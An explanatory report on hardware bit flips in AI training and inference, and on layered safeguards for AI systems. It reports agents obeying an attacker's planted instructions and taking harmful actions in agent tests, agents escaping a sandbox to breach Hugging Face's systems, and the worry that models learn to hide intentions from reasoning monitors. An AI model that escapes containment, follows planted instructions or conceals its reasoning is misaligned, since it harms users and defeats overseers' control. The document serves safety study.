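### Replaying the same inputs on healthy machines

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, starts when engineers notice something suspicious, such as a sudden jump in the loss. Training programs regularly save the model's state in a checkpoint, so SDCHunter can go back and repeat the steps that went wrong:

1. It loads a recent checkpoint, divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same training data.
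2. As the data move from one part of the model to the next, it calculates a fingerprint at each boundary and compares the two halves. Healthy halves produce identical fingerprints.
3. If two groups of GPUs disagree and it is unclear which is right, a third group on spare machines repeats the work, and the majority decides.
4. The engineers remove the suspect group, and training resumes on the remaining machines.
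5. Away from the main job, the suspect group and a healthy one repeat the faulty step. SDCHunter compares all their intermediate results, finds the first that differs and identifies the GPU that produced it.

Step 2 normally takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job resumes within an hour. By the time the study appeared, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs.

All this works only if healthy machines give exactly the same answer, which they normally don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, rounds it to 1,000, and gets 1,000 again after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, often in whatever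 order the parts finish, and the network software can change the order when a connection fails. One of the defective GPUs was wrong by less than 0.001 on average, and rounding differences between healthy machines could easily hide an error that small.

ByteDance therefore made its training deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same bits. The engineers fixed the order of additions and messages and stopped the software from switching between different versions of a calculation. Training still includes random choices, such as the order of the training texts, but the program can repeat them exactly. Deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent and reduced debugging time by 70 per cent.

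A replay also has to resemble the original job closely. When the researchers tried a smaller cluster without these precautions, the change from 128 to 64 GPUs affected the loss more than a defective GPU did. Recording every intermediate result made training about seven times slower in one test. On two GPUs, heavy recording reduced the error rate, apparently because it changed the timing that had triggered the defect.

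### Crashes, spikes and quiet changes

A processor's miscalculation can crash a training job later in the program than the point where the error occurred. In one ByteDance case, the model divided its input among specialised parts called experts. A GPU miscalculated the table assigning pieces of input to experts, and the program crashed several lines later because the sizes no longer matched. The code there was correct, but the error message led engineers to look for a bug in it.

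In another case, the engineers ran the same training job ten times from one checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped in four of the remaining six, but at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

Fault-injection experiments help explain why results vary so much. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU while flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplication. Flips in a number's sign or its digits had no measurable effect on the loss. Flips in the exponent, which sets the number's overall size, sometimes caused jumps in the loss, and flips in the highest exponent bits often produced NaN ("not a number"). Almost any calculation that includes a NaN gives another NaN, so these errors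 can spread until training stops.

Errors in the backward pass did much more damage than errors in the forward pass because they directly change the gradients. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks the gradients when their overall size exceeds a limit, prevented many of the worst effects. But clipping multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the overall size, so if one error makes that size infinite, the factor is zero. In a large training run, the work of thousands of healthy GPUs in that step would then be lost. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient stopped the affected parameters from changing at all.

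The frequency of errors matters too. Without faults, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. Faults in every step raised this to 7.38, faults in one step in ten to 4.77, and faults in one step in a hundred to 4.33. With faults in one step in a thousand, the loss was again 4.30. In 7,664 training runs with error patterns based on simulated GPU defects, Tyagi and colleagues also found that models tolerated rare faults, but that faults in some circuits and number formats could ruin training even at moderate rates.

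However, in Altenbernd and colleagues' main set of experiments, every run with faults ended with different parameters from the matching run without them, even when the loss looked normal.

Xia and colleagues found that the errors with the most lasting effect can be among the hardest to notice. They corrupted different parts of two small language models during training. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the numbers that set how much weight the model gives to other words when processing each word barely changed the loss at first, but left it furthest from normal at the end. They then injected 813 faults into a model with about a billion parameters, an average of about one per training step, with each fault corrupting only ten numbers. The finished model chose the same most likely next word as its fault-free counterpart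 in 94.2 per cent of cases, and checking for NaN and infinity did not improve that figure.

Those faults were far more frequent than real ones. Neither Altenbernd and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested the most common error in Tung and colleagues' simulation, in which a result turns into zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a fault can do than of how much damage a typical training run suffers.

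Both studies also used models at an early stage of training, before developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or follow other safety rules. They measured the loss, changes in the parameters and next-word predictions, so they don't show what silent data corruption does to safety training. The ByteDance studies don't either, because they looked for wrong arithmetic and disrupted training. A fault that leaves the loss normal could in principle weaken behaviour the loss doesn't measure, but these results give no reason to think that random errors would weaken safety behaviour in particular.

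One remedy is to scale gradients up during training so that bit flips are less likely to enlarge them. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Flipping the exponent bit worth 16 changes the number by a factor of 65,536. A gradient that is far too large can change the whole model, while one that is far too small does little harm. Gradients are usually small numbers with many 0s in the exponent, so most harmful flips enlarge them. Xia and colleagues multiplied all gradients by 32,768 during the backward pass, which changed many of those 0s to 1s, and divided by the same number before adjusting the parameters. With ten corrupted numbers per fault, this alone reduced the damage to the billion-parameter model's final loss by about 98 per cent. With 100,000 corrupted numbers it was not enough, because some values became infinite.

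### Repeating the work on the same GPU

Both ByteDance studies attribute the errors to lasting defects in particular GPUs rather than one-off particle strikes. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. One GPU with a memory fault passed all its tests after a restart, then failed again a month later. Lei and colleagues call these faults permanent, but they were also intermittent, because the GPUs gave correct answers most of the time. The two studies come from the same company and may include some of the same GPUs, so they do not independently confirm each other.

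Lasting defects weaken any safeguard that repeats a calculation on the same device. After a particle strike, the repeat is almost certain to be correct, but a defective circuit may make the same mistake again. Suppose one GPU in a thousand is defective and gets a certain calculation wrong half the time. If two GPUs chosen at random do the calculation, the chance that both are wrong is 0.0005 × 0.0005, or one in 4 million. If one GPU does it twice, the chance that both results are wrong is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000. If a defective GPU is always wrong, the chance that every result is wrong stays at one in a thousand, however many times the GPU repeats the calculation. This is the common-cause problem of the beta-factor model, with the defect as the shared cause.

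Two wrong answers escape detection only if they are identical. This is quite possible, since the GPU that Lei and colleagues tested 920,000 times produced only three different wrong results. AEGIS's recomputation check has the same weakness, because it compares two results from one GPU, and both may contain the same error. This weakness may partly explain why every incident Lei and colleagues recorded was irregular. A GPU that always made the same mistake would have passed the check that found most of their cases, although their other methods might have caught it.

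Repeating the work is much more effective against very rare errors. If a GPU gets a calculation wrong once in 100 million attempts, the second attempt will almost certainly be right, and the difference between the two results will reveal the error. Ordinary tests are least likely to find defects that cause such rare errors. But the GPU remains defective, so engineers still need to replace it or keep checking its work.

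The published results for repeating work on the same GPU are therefore probably too favourable. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that flags unusually large parameter changes and repeats the suspicious training step. This restored the final loss to its normal level in all three models and slowed training by about 1 per cent. But they switched off the injected fault during the repeat, so it behaved like a particle strike. Xia and colleagues also assumed that a fault would not affect both attempts in the same way.

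Altenbernd and colleagues expect that repeating a computation on real hardware will usually give a different result, because a GPU does not always assign the same work to the same circuits. However, ByteDance's deterministic training fixes some of these assignments so that results match exactly. These settings make it possible to compare results, but they could also send the repeated work back to the same defective circuit.

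Using a second GPU avoids this, provided the two don't share a defect that gives the same wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues consider a shared defect unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and, in their experience, fail independently. Two of their four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication failed in the same number formats, which could point to a weakness in the design. But they may still have produced different wrong numbers, and SDCHunter would miss the fault only if every group it compared produced the same wrong result.

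## Whether a flipped bit could make an AI system harmful

Defective GPUs can spoil a model during training, and bits can also flip in a finished model while it is in use. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have worried that one flipped bit could reverse a system's goal, so that it works towards whatever its designers wanted least. Today's language models don't store a goal in a form that one bit could reverse. In experiments, random flips mostly did little or caused obvious failures. But one fault made a model more likely to obey instructions planted by an attacker, without making it worse at its ordinary tasks.

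### A goal with a sign bit

Computers usually store a fractional number with one bit for its sign, so flipping that bit turns 7.5 into −7.5. Suppose a program gives every possible future a score V and works towards the one with the highest score. A good future scores 10, an empty universe 0, and a universe full of suffering −100. If a bit flip reverses the sign of V, the scores become −10, 0 and 100, and the program works towards the universe full of suffering.

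*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital article by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. Yudkowsky argues that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with broad, human-like abilities, should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome. An AGI that contains an exact statement of human values, V, breaks this principle, because maximising V and maximising −V differ by one sign.

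Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep an AGI well away from outcomes worse than death, which are a much smaller target than ordinary catastrophes. He does not think they can keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, because any AGI powerful enough to be very useful is close to one that could destroy the world. In his view, designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead there. He compares this to a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17, which is very close in design to one that gives −34, though nobody worries much about that.

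One possible patch is to add a harmless worst outcome. The AGI would maximise U = V + W, where W gives an enormous penalty to something pointless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. Suppose the paper scores −1,000 and the suffering −100. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of U, the paper scores 1,000 and the suffering only 100, so the AGI fills the universe with paper. Everyone still dies, but the AGI does not cause the suffering. Like the spring on the boiler's gas valve, the patch makes the failure less harmful but does not prevent the fault.

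Yudkowsky argues that this patch would not work, because an AGI that could design its own successor would remove it. Nobody would have a reason to make that piece of paper if W did not single it out, so the AGI could make the paper less likely by leaving W out of its successor, and doing so would score higher under U. He suggests choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. The penalty would have to be small enough that the AGI did not spend all its effort on avoiding the event.

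Whether the patch works also depends on which sign flips. If the fault reverses V but not W, the suffering scores 100 and the paper still scores −1,000, so the patch gives no protection. If the fault reverses W but not V, the paper scores 1,000 and the good future scores only 10. The AGI then fills the universe with paper even though its description of human values is intact, so the patch would have added a sign bit that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

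Yudkowsky prefers to leave a full description of human values out of an early AGI, so that reversing its goal could not pick out the worst outcome. The AGI would do limited tasks and avoid all effects on the world that its operators had not approved. If people labelled examples to train it, they could give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label.

One reader objected under the article, pointing out that an AGI built this way would not care which of the two outcomes happened if it had to choose. Another could not see how a system could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since valuing something means preferring it to the alternative. This second objection is hard to avoid for language models because they learn from large amounts of human writing, much of it about suffering.

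### The reversed reward of 2019

OpenAI researchers once reversed a training goal by accident, through a programming mistake rather than a hardware fault. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) identifies it as a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. A second network, the reward model, predicted a rating r for each text. The training program also subtracted a penalty if the model drifted away from natural language, so the score had the form

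r − βk,

where k measures the drift and β sets the size of the penalty.

Reversing the sign of the whole score gives −r + βk, which rewards the model for drifting as well as for bad ratings, and usually produces gibberish. But the bug, introduced when the team reorganised its code, also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled for that term, leaving −r − βk, so training pushed the model towards the lowest possible ratings while keeping its text fluent. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

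The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only afterwards. They suggested that letting any rater halt the training could have prevented it, much as a Toyota factory worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

A hardware fault could in principle do the same. Suppose a training program multiplies every rating by a scale factor that it keeps in memory. Flipping the sign bit of that factor turns r − βk into −r − βk. But at the rate IBM measured at sea level, about 1.4 flips per bit in a trillion hours, the chance of that bit flipping during a 1,000-hour run is about one in 700 million. A flip in a single rating would matter much less, because it would affect only one of the many texts the model learns from. Programmers' sign mistakes are a far more likely cause. Watching what the model writes during training guards against both.

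### Would anyone notice in time?

The OpenAI bug prompted a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI alignment. The discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, asked whether the bug made Yudkowsky's scenario more likely than people had assumed.

Several replies argued that it did not. One pointed out that nearly everything else in the AGI would have to work perfectly. The AGI would need an accurate description of human values and the ability to act on it. With a poor description, it could not identify what people most want to avoid, though it might still kill everyone by using them as raw material.

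Another commenter argued that developers would see the problem and switch the system off. They estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. In their experience, such a mistake usually stopped a system from learning anything. They thought the bug was more plausible if developers inserted a written goal into a system that was already very capable, but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way.

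One dissenter answered that the mistake had already happened at a major AI company, and that greater care would lower the probability only by a factor of ten or so. This participant started from a rough estimate of 1 in 3,000 and lowered it by about a factor of ten in response to the replies. The risk still seemed too high to them for an outcome this bad, especially since an extra hour checking the code might have prevented the OpenAI bug. Others worried that an AGI might learn faster than expected or hide the error from its developers. The reply was that a system needs time to learn to deceive people, and a reversed goal would show before then.

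These probabilities are based on personal judgement, not data. The commenter who estimated one in a million said they went no lower only because extremely small probabilities are hard to trust. The argument that someone would notice the error is convincing for an error at the start of training, although OpenAI's researchers noticed theirs only at the end. It is weaker for a fault in a finished system, which already has all its abilities. The danger from such a fault depends on whether one flipped bit can reverse a trained network's goal.

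### Why a trained network has no single sign to flip

The reward in OpenAI's experiment was part of the training program, and a model no longer needs it after training. What remains is billions of parameters, most of them weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Each weight has its own sign. The network mostly computes sums of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the w's are weights and the x's are inputs. Suppose a sum has 4,096 terms, each of which is 1 or −1 at random. The total is typically about 64 away from zero, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Reversing the sign of one weight changes the total by 2, or about 3 per cent of that. Turning a total of 64 into −64 would take 64 flips, all in weights whose terms are positive. To reverse the sum for every possible input, a fault would have to flip the signs of all 4,096 weights, and a large model computes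 millions of such sums.

Some models do have sign bits that many weights share. To save memory, developers often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers and multiply each group by a common scale factor. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, note that damage to one scale factor can affect a whole group of weights. In the format they use, each group contains the weights for one output, so flipping the factor's sign bit would reverse that output. This is the closest a language model comes to Yudkowsky's scenario, but it reverses only one of a layer's many outputs, not the system's goal.

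Research on refusals also suggests that no single switch controls a model's safety behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that copied weights from models with safety training into matching models without it. Copying the weights of the MLP layers, which process each word's data separately, increased refusals of malicious requests at least 2.7 times more than copying the attention weights did. Refusal is therefore concentrated in certain parts of the network, but these parts also depend on one another. In five of the six sequences tested, adding more blocks from the safety-trained model sometimes made refusals less frequent.

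Preferences stored across many weights can still reverse. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training on 1,000 harmful examples from one subject area reversed a reward model's preferences in seven other areas. Each example was a pair of answers with the worse one marked as better. A trained network may therefore be quite close to one with the opposite preferences. But training adjusts many weights together to fit the examples, while a random fault changes one or a few weights in no particular direction.

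### Random flips that ruin a small model

Spreading behaviour over many weights does not protect a model from every fault. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters. In each trial, they flipped each bit in its main weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The model collapsed in 26 trials (5.2 per cent), which they defined as a perplexity above 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 100 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely words. The worst trial reached 6,442, but most stayed close to normal.

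These trials involved far more flips than ordinary accidents would cause. The model has about 85 million such 8-bit weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. At IBM's sea-level rate, memory without error correction would take about 24,000 years to accumulate that proportion of errors.

However, a single flip was sometimes enough to ruin the model. Liu and Chen found such bits by searching through the flips in some of the collapsed trials. All the ones they traced were in weights that multiply the same input, channel 706. Its values reach about 6, while its neighbours' mostly lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The input multiplies any error in a weight, so the same flip does about 30 times as much damage in these weights.

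If a single flip caused each of the 26 collapses, then roughly one random flip in 4 million is destructive, which means about 180 destructive bits in the whole model. The true number may be lower, since some collapses may have needed several flips together.

Liu and Chen's remedy is to spread the large input over many channels before the multiplication. If X contains the inputs and W the weights, a rotation matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix, gives

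XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The product is the same, apart from rounding, but the inputs are more even. The simplest version replaces the values a and b of two channels with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 6 and 0 both become 4.24. Spread evenly over all 768 channels in that part of OPT-125M, a value of 6 would contribute about 0.22 to each, which is close to normal.

With this protection, none of the tested models collapsed in 1,000 trials with random flips. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the method slowed prompt processing by 5 to 14 per cent and the generation of each word by up to 10 per cent. It doesn't protect the scale factors or some other parameters. Random trials also don't measure safety against attackers, who can do much more damage with far fewer flips by choosing which bits to flip.

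A collapsed model produces useless output rather than malicious output, and the output is so poor that users would normally notice. A fault that changes what the model does but leaves it fluent would be harder to spot.

### Two flipped bits in an AI agent

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, looked for such changes in AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by using software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Errors can build up over a long task. As *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) explains, a language model generates each word from the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. An agent also acts on its mistakes, but it can see the results and may correct itself.

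For each faulty run, the researchers chose one weight at random and flipped two of its bits. The wrong weight stayed in place until the run ended, while the tools and the rest of the software worked correctly. The study covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, of which more than 2,400 were clean and more than 4,300 had a fault. It used three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters and three sets of tests:

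- HomeBench, in which the model turns requests into commands for household devices.
- AgentDojo, in which an agent uses tools while an attacker's instructions are hidden in the material it reads.
- Agentic Misalignment, in which an agent makes important decisions by itself and may choose a harmful action.

Most faults did not stop the agents from doing their work. On HomeBench, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study. The table shows the results of the other two tests, with clean runs first and faulty runs second. The column on planted instructions covers only runs in which the agent saw the instructions and still did its task correctly.

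| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed | Obeyed planted instructions | Took harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56.0% → 52.3% | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.0% → 57.0% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 32.0% → 28.4% | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

One model completed more tasks with faults than without them. A random fault is unlikely to improve a model, so this suggests that differences of several percentage points can arise by chance.

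The most obvious failure was a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its output limit. Token storms occurred in 1.3 to 11.3 per cent of faulty AgentDojo runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from one. Faults increased the main model's output by 38 per cent across the three sets of tests, and runs with token storms produced 96 per cent of that increase.

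The number format may explain why a single bad weight caused so many storms. Models of this kind usually store weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Most weights are smaller than 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit of such a number multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A random pair of bits includes that bit 12.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the 11.3 per cent of runs with storms in the main model. The other two models had far fewer storms, so the format can't be the whole explanation. In Liu and Chen's 8-bit whole numbers, a flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, which may be why destructive flips were so much rarer there.

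Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed tool call, a command that the tool could not read. Some noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, while others checked their command against the tool's instructions and corrected it. The agents completed the task in 3.3 to 25.9 per cent of cases with such errors, depending on the model.

Other faults produced fluent text and valid commands with the wrong content. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without good reason, and a third reported a problem to the wrong person. Software that checks only a command's form would catch none of these errors.

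The study also tests the sign-flip worry indirectly. A random pair of bits in a 16-bit weight includes the sign bit one time in eight, so more than 500 of the faulty runs probably had a weight with the wrong sign. None of the reported results resembles a reversed goal. Rubey and colleagues do not separate their results by which bit flipped, so the averages could hide a smaller effect of sign flips.

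### Did the faults make one model more harmful?

Qwen3.6-27B's rise in harmful actions, from 33.3 per cent of clean runs to 42.2 per cent of faulty ones, looks like the most worrying result. Rubey and colleagues do not state the number of runs, but all the Agentic Misalignment figures are consistent with 18 clean runs and 89 or 90 faulty ones for each model. That would mean Qwen3.6-27B took a harmful action in 6 of 18 clean runs and 38 of 90 faulty ones.

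The difference is 8.9 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.333 × 0.667/18 + 0.422 × 0.578/90) ≈ 0.123,

or 12.3 points. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 33. If faults had no effect at all, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The percentages would also fit twice as many runs, but the interval would still include zero.

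Chance can therefore easily explain the rise, as well as the falls in the other two models, where the clean figure of 5.6 per cent represents one harmful run out of 18. Across all three models, the agents took harmful actions in 8 of 54 clean runs (14.8 per cent) and 45 of 268 faulty ones (16.8 per cent).

The results don't show that faults are harmless either, because the interval for the main model includes a doubling of harmful actions. The researchers would need about 460 clean runs and 460 faulty ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real increase of nine points. They acknowledge that future work needs more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

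### One fault that left the agent's work intact

The evidence that a fault can make an agent less secure comes from a single fault. On average, random faults barely changed how often agents obeyed planted instructions. But Rubey and colleagues chose one fault that had made the main model obey such instructions, put it back into the model and reran all the AgentDojo tests. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31 to 43 per cent, while the share of tasks completed went from 56 to 58 per cent. In the tests set in the workplace messaging program Slack, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 57 to 92 per cent.

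The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, which the paper does not give. With 100 tests, the 95 per cent interval for the overall rise would run from about −1 to 25 points, so chance could just about explain the rise. With 400, the interval would run from 5 to 19. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in the Slack tests, even if there were just 20 of them, but picking out the most affected group after seeing the results exaggerates its importance.

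The researchers picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows what a fault can do but not how often that happens. Random faults barely changed the average, so faults like this one must be rare, have small effects or be balanced by others that make the model more resistant.

This fault is worrying because an operator who ran only ordinary quality tests would see the agent still doing its work and conclude that nothing was wrong. The agent lost part of its resistance to people who might give it a harmful goal, although the fault did not itself give it one. Similarly, the corrupted limit in the boiler made no difference until the water overheated.

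### Would the memory catch a two-bit error?

Rubey and colleagues used two-bit faults because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs can't repair them. But it can usually detect them, so if both flips happened while the weight was stored in such memory, the GPU should report an error and stop using the corrupted weight.

Such reports do appear in GPU error logs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that the H100 GPUs in Delta, an American supercomputer, had logged 10 double-bit errors and 9 contained uncorrectable memory errors since August 2024. "Contained" means that the GPU limited the error to the affected program. The logs include only errors that the hardware detected, so they don't show how many went undetected.

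A two-bit error in a weight can still go unnoticed. The device may have no error-correcting memory, or the operator may have switched it off to save space. A third flip in the same group can make the error look correctable. A defective processor may also corrupt the weight before storing it, for example while converting it to another format, and the memory then protects the wrong value. Errors from defective processors often affect more than one bit. In Tung and colleagues' simulation of defective GPU circuits, single-bit flips made up less than 40 per cent of bit-flip events.

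The experiments therefore show what happens after a two-bit error has escaped detection. They don't measure the risk for a real agent, which also depends on how often errors escape. In a data centre with working error-correcting memory, only a small fraction of two-bit memory errors should escape, but ByteDance's case of a flipped bit that the error-correcting code neither repaired nor reported shows that some do.

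### Finding and repairing a wrong weight

A finished model's weights normally don't change while people use it, so a corrupted weight is easier to detect than an error during training. An operator can calculate a checksum of all the weights when the model is loaded, then recalculate it regularly. If the checksum changes, reloading the model from a good copy repairs the damage, even if nobody knows which weight was wrong. A model with 27 billion 16-bit weights takes up 54 gigabytes, but a GPU typically reads all of them for each word it generates, so reading them once more every few minutes should add little work.

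Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, address cases where reloading or comparing the whole model is impractical because large models take a long time to move across a network and the saved copy may have errors. If a clean copy is available, their method runs it and the suspect model on the same input and compares the intermediate results to find the block, or group of layers, where they diverge. It then compares short fingerprints of the weights in that area and restores only the weights whose fingerprints differ.

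Without a clean copy, the method has to find the damage from the model's behaviour. Each block adds its result to the data passing through the network:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αFᵢ(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the data entering block i, Fᵢ is the block's calculation and α is normally 1. The method changes α for one block at a time, using eight values from 0.6 to 1.4, and adds up how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changes. Suppose these changes add up to 0.2 for most blocks but 5 for one of them. That block has an unusually strong influence on the output and is probably damaged. The method then reduces its influence, which limits the harm but leaves the wrong weight in place.

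This method would probably miss the fault that made Rubey and colleagues' agent more obedient to attackers, because it looks for a block with an abnormal effect on the loss, and the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. A comparison with a clean copy is more likely to catch the fault, because even a harmless-looking change in a weight can alter the intermediate results.

Karamat and colleagues also describe earlier repair methods, including one for image-recognition networks that replaces the last bit of every weight with a parity bit and sets any weight that fails the check to zero. Setting a weight to zero removes one term from a sum, which usually does much less harm than a huge wrong number. The method kept accuracy above 85 per cent when 2 bits in 100,000 had flipped. But a parity check can't detect two flips in the same weight, so it would have caught none of Rubey and colleagues'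 faults.

Another method, LM-Fix, passes a fixed test input through a language model and compares the result with a stored reference. If they differ, it finds the damaged layer and reconstructs its weights from redundant data, which increase memory use by up to 5 per cent. It can miss flips that barely change the result for that input. Unlike a checksum of the weights, this kind of test also checks the processor's calculations, so it can sometimes reveal a GPU that reads the right weights but multiplies them incorrectly.

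## Layered safeguards for AI systems

A checksum can show that a model's weights are intact, but the model may still have learned to do harmful things. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks in July 2026 escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents did this by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure, without any hardware fault.

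Developers don't have a training method that reliably prevents such behaviour, so they use defence in depth, layering several safety measures so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. As with the boiler's failsafes, the benefit depends on how often the layers fail together. Unlike a boiler, a capable AI system can also look for gaps in its safeguards.

### The layers at OpenAI

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three groups of safeguards at OpenAI. Alignment training makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security measures limit what a model can reach. People review the plans and the alarms.

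OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. The models run in sandboxes, which restrict what a program may do, inside virtual machines on a cluster with no live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out so engineers can find the gaps. Once employees or customers use a model, the model needs wider access, so the company has to rely more on alignment.

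Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitoring in several stages: small detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, other models check its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole record and alert a person. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security breach is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

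OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to write a safety case for human review before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a procedure in which another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

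OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Aircraft makers can draw on millions of flight hours on similar designs, but each new generation of AI models may behave in ways its predecessors did not. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

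*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes one of these layers, Control Room, a central service that must authorise a research job before a model produces any output for it. When a person or a monitoring system stops a job, the service refuses all further requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to have full effect because the service uses a cache to handle the volume of requests. Control Room is a failsafe in the strict sense because every request fails if it breaks down, much as the boiler's gas valve closes when the current stops.

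OpenAI built this control into the software that runs the models, not into the code of each research job, so a fault in a job can't disable the mechanism that stops it. This follows Koopman's advice for cars. However, the 35 seconds begin only after a person or automated system decides to intervene, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results.

### Did one layer hold when another failed?

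In the clearest example, from September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the network's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses. Containment failed, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

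OpenAI also replayed the record of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI expanded it after the incident and knew what it had to catch.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and replayed a small set of the failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The blogger thezvi objected that a developer who keeps patching one problem after another is sitting on a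 time bomb. Replaying known failures can't answer that objection, because it concerns failures nobody has seen yet. NORAD's repairs after June 1980 had the same limitation.

The layers also depend on one another. Monitors work better when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. If training rewarded reasoning that merely looked harmless, the model could learn to hide its intentions. A mistake in training would then disable part of the monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the reasoning from the automatic graders used in training.

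Similar training may be another link between the layers, and one that is harder to remove. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the model under test, its monitors and the models that search for gaps were all trained in similar ways, they may all overlook the same things.

### Which techniques fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this kind of overlap for alignment techniques. Their paper first appeared in October 2025 and has since come out in conference proceedings. They compared seven techniques:

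- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI system that follows written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the student will do better than its teacher.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
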